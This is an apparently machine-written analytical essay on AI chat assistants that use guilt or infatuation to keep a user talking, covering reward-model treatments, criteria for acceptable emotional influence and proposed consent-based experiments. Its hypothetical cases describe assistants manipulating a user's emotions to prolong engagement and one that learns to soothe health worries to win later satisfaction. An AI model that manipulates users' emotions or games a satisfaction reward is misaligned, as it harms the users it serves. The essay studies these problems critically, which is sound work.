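For Dana, this means scoring the reminder as if she felt no guilt. The reminder affects her only through guilt, so it scores no higher than saying goodnight. The assistant still gets credit for the effect that news has through her beliefs. In the mixed example, it would get credit for raising her chance of staying from 12 to 50 percent, but not for the further rise to 88 percent. The designer does not need to decide how guilty Dana ought to feel.

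An assistant trained in this way gains nothing by making Dana feel guilty, but it may still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for states that accidental influence is unlikely to harm. They suggest political beliefs might qualify. Guilt seems a worse candidate, since one tactless remark can cause it. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that experiments generally cannot identify the effects the method needs beyond a single time step. For a long conversation, the designer would have to rely on a model of how guilt develops.

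The fact that every message affects a user's mood may not justify a company in having its assistant choose the effect it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges with an example. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

### Guilt as just another cost

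An economist could object that guilt needs no special treatment. Leaving would make Dana feel guilty, and she weighs that unpleasant feeling as she would weigh a taxi fare. Elster (1998), in *Emotions and Economic Theory*, discusses choices in which an emotion and self-interest favor different actions. The objector sees no such conflict, because avoiding guilt is one of Dana's interests. Similarly, *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that emotional experience is compatible with a theory in which people choose whatever promises the most reward, with delayed rewards counting for less. Someone deciding between the stairs and an unreliable elevator imagines taking each and compares the effort. Dana could compare going to bed guilty with staying up in the same way. The paper concedes that there are no experimental data on the motives within emotions.

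This prediction may well be right. The small model subtracts guilt from the value of leaving just as it would subtract a fare, so it would give the same 12 percent if the assistant charged Dana 4 to close the window. But her sensible response to the charge would not show that the assistant was entitled to impose it. Similarly, a model can predict that someone will give a robber her wallet, because that is the better of the two options he has left her, but the prediction does not show that he has a right to demand it.

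Treating guilt as a loss also hides who bears it. When Uber raises a driver's pay to persuade her, it gives up money, so it has a reason to stop. The assistant gives up nothing by making a remark about Dana's sister, but Dana goes from 5 to 3.

The objector could accept all this and say that it is wrong to burden people needlessly, whether with guilt or a fee. That reasonably explains what is wrong with the reminder, but not with infatuation, which leaves Dana with 7 instead of 5 by her own valuation at the time. It is also too broad, because a friend who makes someone feel guilty about a broken promise burdens them too, and is often right to do so.

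### When emotional influence is acceptable

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. It identifies manipulation mainly by an undisclosed aim that the user has not consented to. An app that announced its aim of keeping people talking might not fit that description, but its remarks would make Dana feel just as guilty. A designer therefore needs some way to judge the influence itself. Four criteria are plausible, but each has counterexamples.

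An influence might be acceptable if the feeling it causes fits the facts. Noggle imagines that Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only regret is appropriate, and he could do this without lying. Paul fails this criterion, and so does the reminder to Dana, whose calm valuation had already taken her sister into account. But Jack passes when he uses Jill's anxiety to win an argument about the holidays, because her job really is at risk. For such cases, Noggle adds that an emotion should draw attention only to what is relevant to the decision, though he admits that no procedure can determine what is relevant. The criterion is too strict in other cases, such as when a novel makes readers grieve for people who never existed, since they are usually grateful for it.

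Another test is whether the person would agree to the influence while calm. Dana might want a health assistant to be harsh with her, and could then hardly complain about the message in Klenk's example, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". But people can calmly agree to things that harm them. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on changing reward functions, describe a therapy chatbot that learns from a user's initial preferences. If those preferences favor unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them. The test would also let wrongdoers veto attempts to stop them. A man calmly planning to cheat his business partner would not consent to a guilt appeal, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not even count as manipulation.

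A standard of later endorsement would allow influence that people resist at first and appreciate afterwards. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues accept that an assistant might cause short-term discomfort for the sake of long-term growth, and that it could use information and sound argument to change a user's behavior if the user wants that. But influence can also change what a person endorses. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her later satisfaction, the assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely content.

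Economists can observe whether people go out of their way to avoid an influence, as the households near Chicago did by staying away from the door. But avoidance is an imperfect test of whether an influence is wrong, because people also avoid guilt they deserve. A man who owes his brother money may cross the street to avoid him, even though the brother is entitled to ask for it. The test can also miss influences that are pleasant, such as the chatbot that the blogger fell in love with and kept going back to, and appeals that people do not see coming.

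The last two criteria protect poorly against infatuation, because both rely on people who may be enjoying it. Fit and calm agreement are more likely to catch it. Calm agreement would also allow the news about Dana's sister, if Dana generally wants to hear when her family needs her, but not a reminder meant only to keep her online. A designer who had to choose one criterion would do best with calm agreement by a well-informed person, with some exception for guilt the person deserves. An assistant probably couldn't apply that exception reliably, because it would have to judge what Dana owes her sister.

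### Measurements that would identify the model

An app could test the model on adults who agree to receive reminders on some evenings without being told which ones. While calm, each user would write down a few true facts about people who matter to her. When she said goodbye, the assistant would choose at random between saying goodnight, asking her to stay without giving a reason, and bringing up one of these facts. On other evenings, it would bring up one of them ten or twenty minutes before the time she had said she wanted to leave. The assistant would ask about her beliefs before and after the reminder to check whether it had told her anything new.

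The encodings make different predictions about these evenings:

- If guilt changes her utility and fades, the reminder should work best at the goodbye and less well ten or twenty minutes earlier. With Dana's numbers, the chance of leaving would be 12, 50 and 73 percent.
- If guilt depends only on beliefs, the reminder should have no effect at any delay unless her beliefs change.
- If she is avoiding a refusal, the request without a reason should work as well as the reminder, and neither should work if she can have a timer close the chat for her.
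- If the reminder works through attention, a question about her plans for the morning, asked right after it, should cancel most of the effect.
- If emotion only adds noise, she should never stay more than half the time.

Small random bonuses for leaving would distinguish a change in value from a change in noise. With Dana's numbers, a bonus worth 2 raises her chance of leaving after a reminder to 50 percent, and a bonus worth 4 raises it to 88. If the reminder had also halved her β, the first bonus would still give 50 percent, but the second would give only 73. The bonus that makes her indifferent measures how far the values moved, and how steeply her chance of leaving rises around that point measures the noise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that behavior alone cannot in general reveal both what people want and how they choose, so programs must either assume how people choose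 or learn it from data. Experiments with known bonuses could supply such data.

The researchers could ask users immediately whether the induced feeling is good or bad, since people may misremember it later. The questions might change what users do, so only a random half should receive them. The researchers could also ask each user, before an evening begins, how much she would need to be paid to accept a reminder. If Dana predicted her own reactions correctly, she would ask for about 2 to accept the guilt and would pay about 2 to become infatuated, even though both feelings make her stay equally often. With a projection bias α of 0.6, she would ask for only about 1.5 to accept the guilt, which would understate the harm by a quarter.

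People who volunteer for such a study may mind guilt appeals less than others do, and the reminders may have less effect on people who know they might get them. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on an unsuspecting user. The researchers would also have to keep track of anyone who stopped using the app after a reminder, because leaving those users out of the analysis would remove the people who disliked the reminders most.
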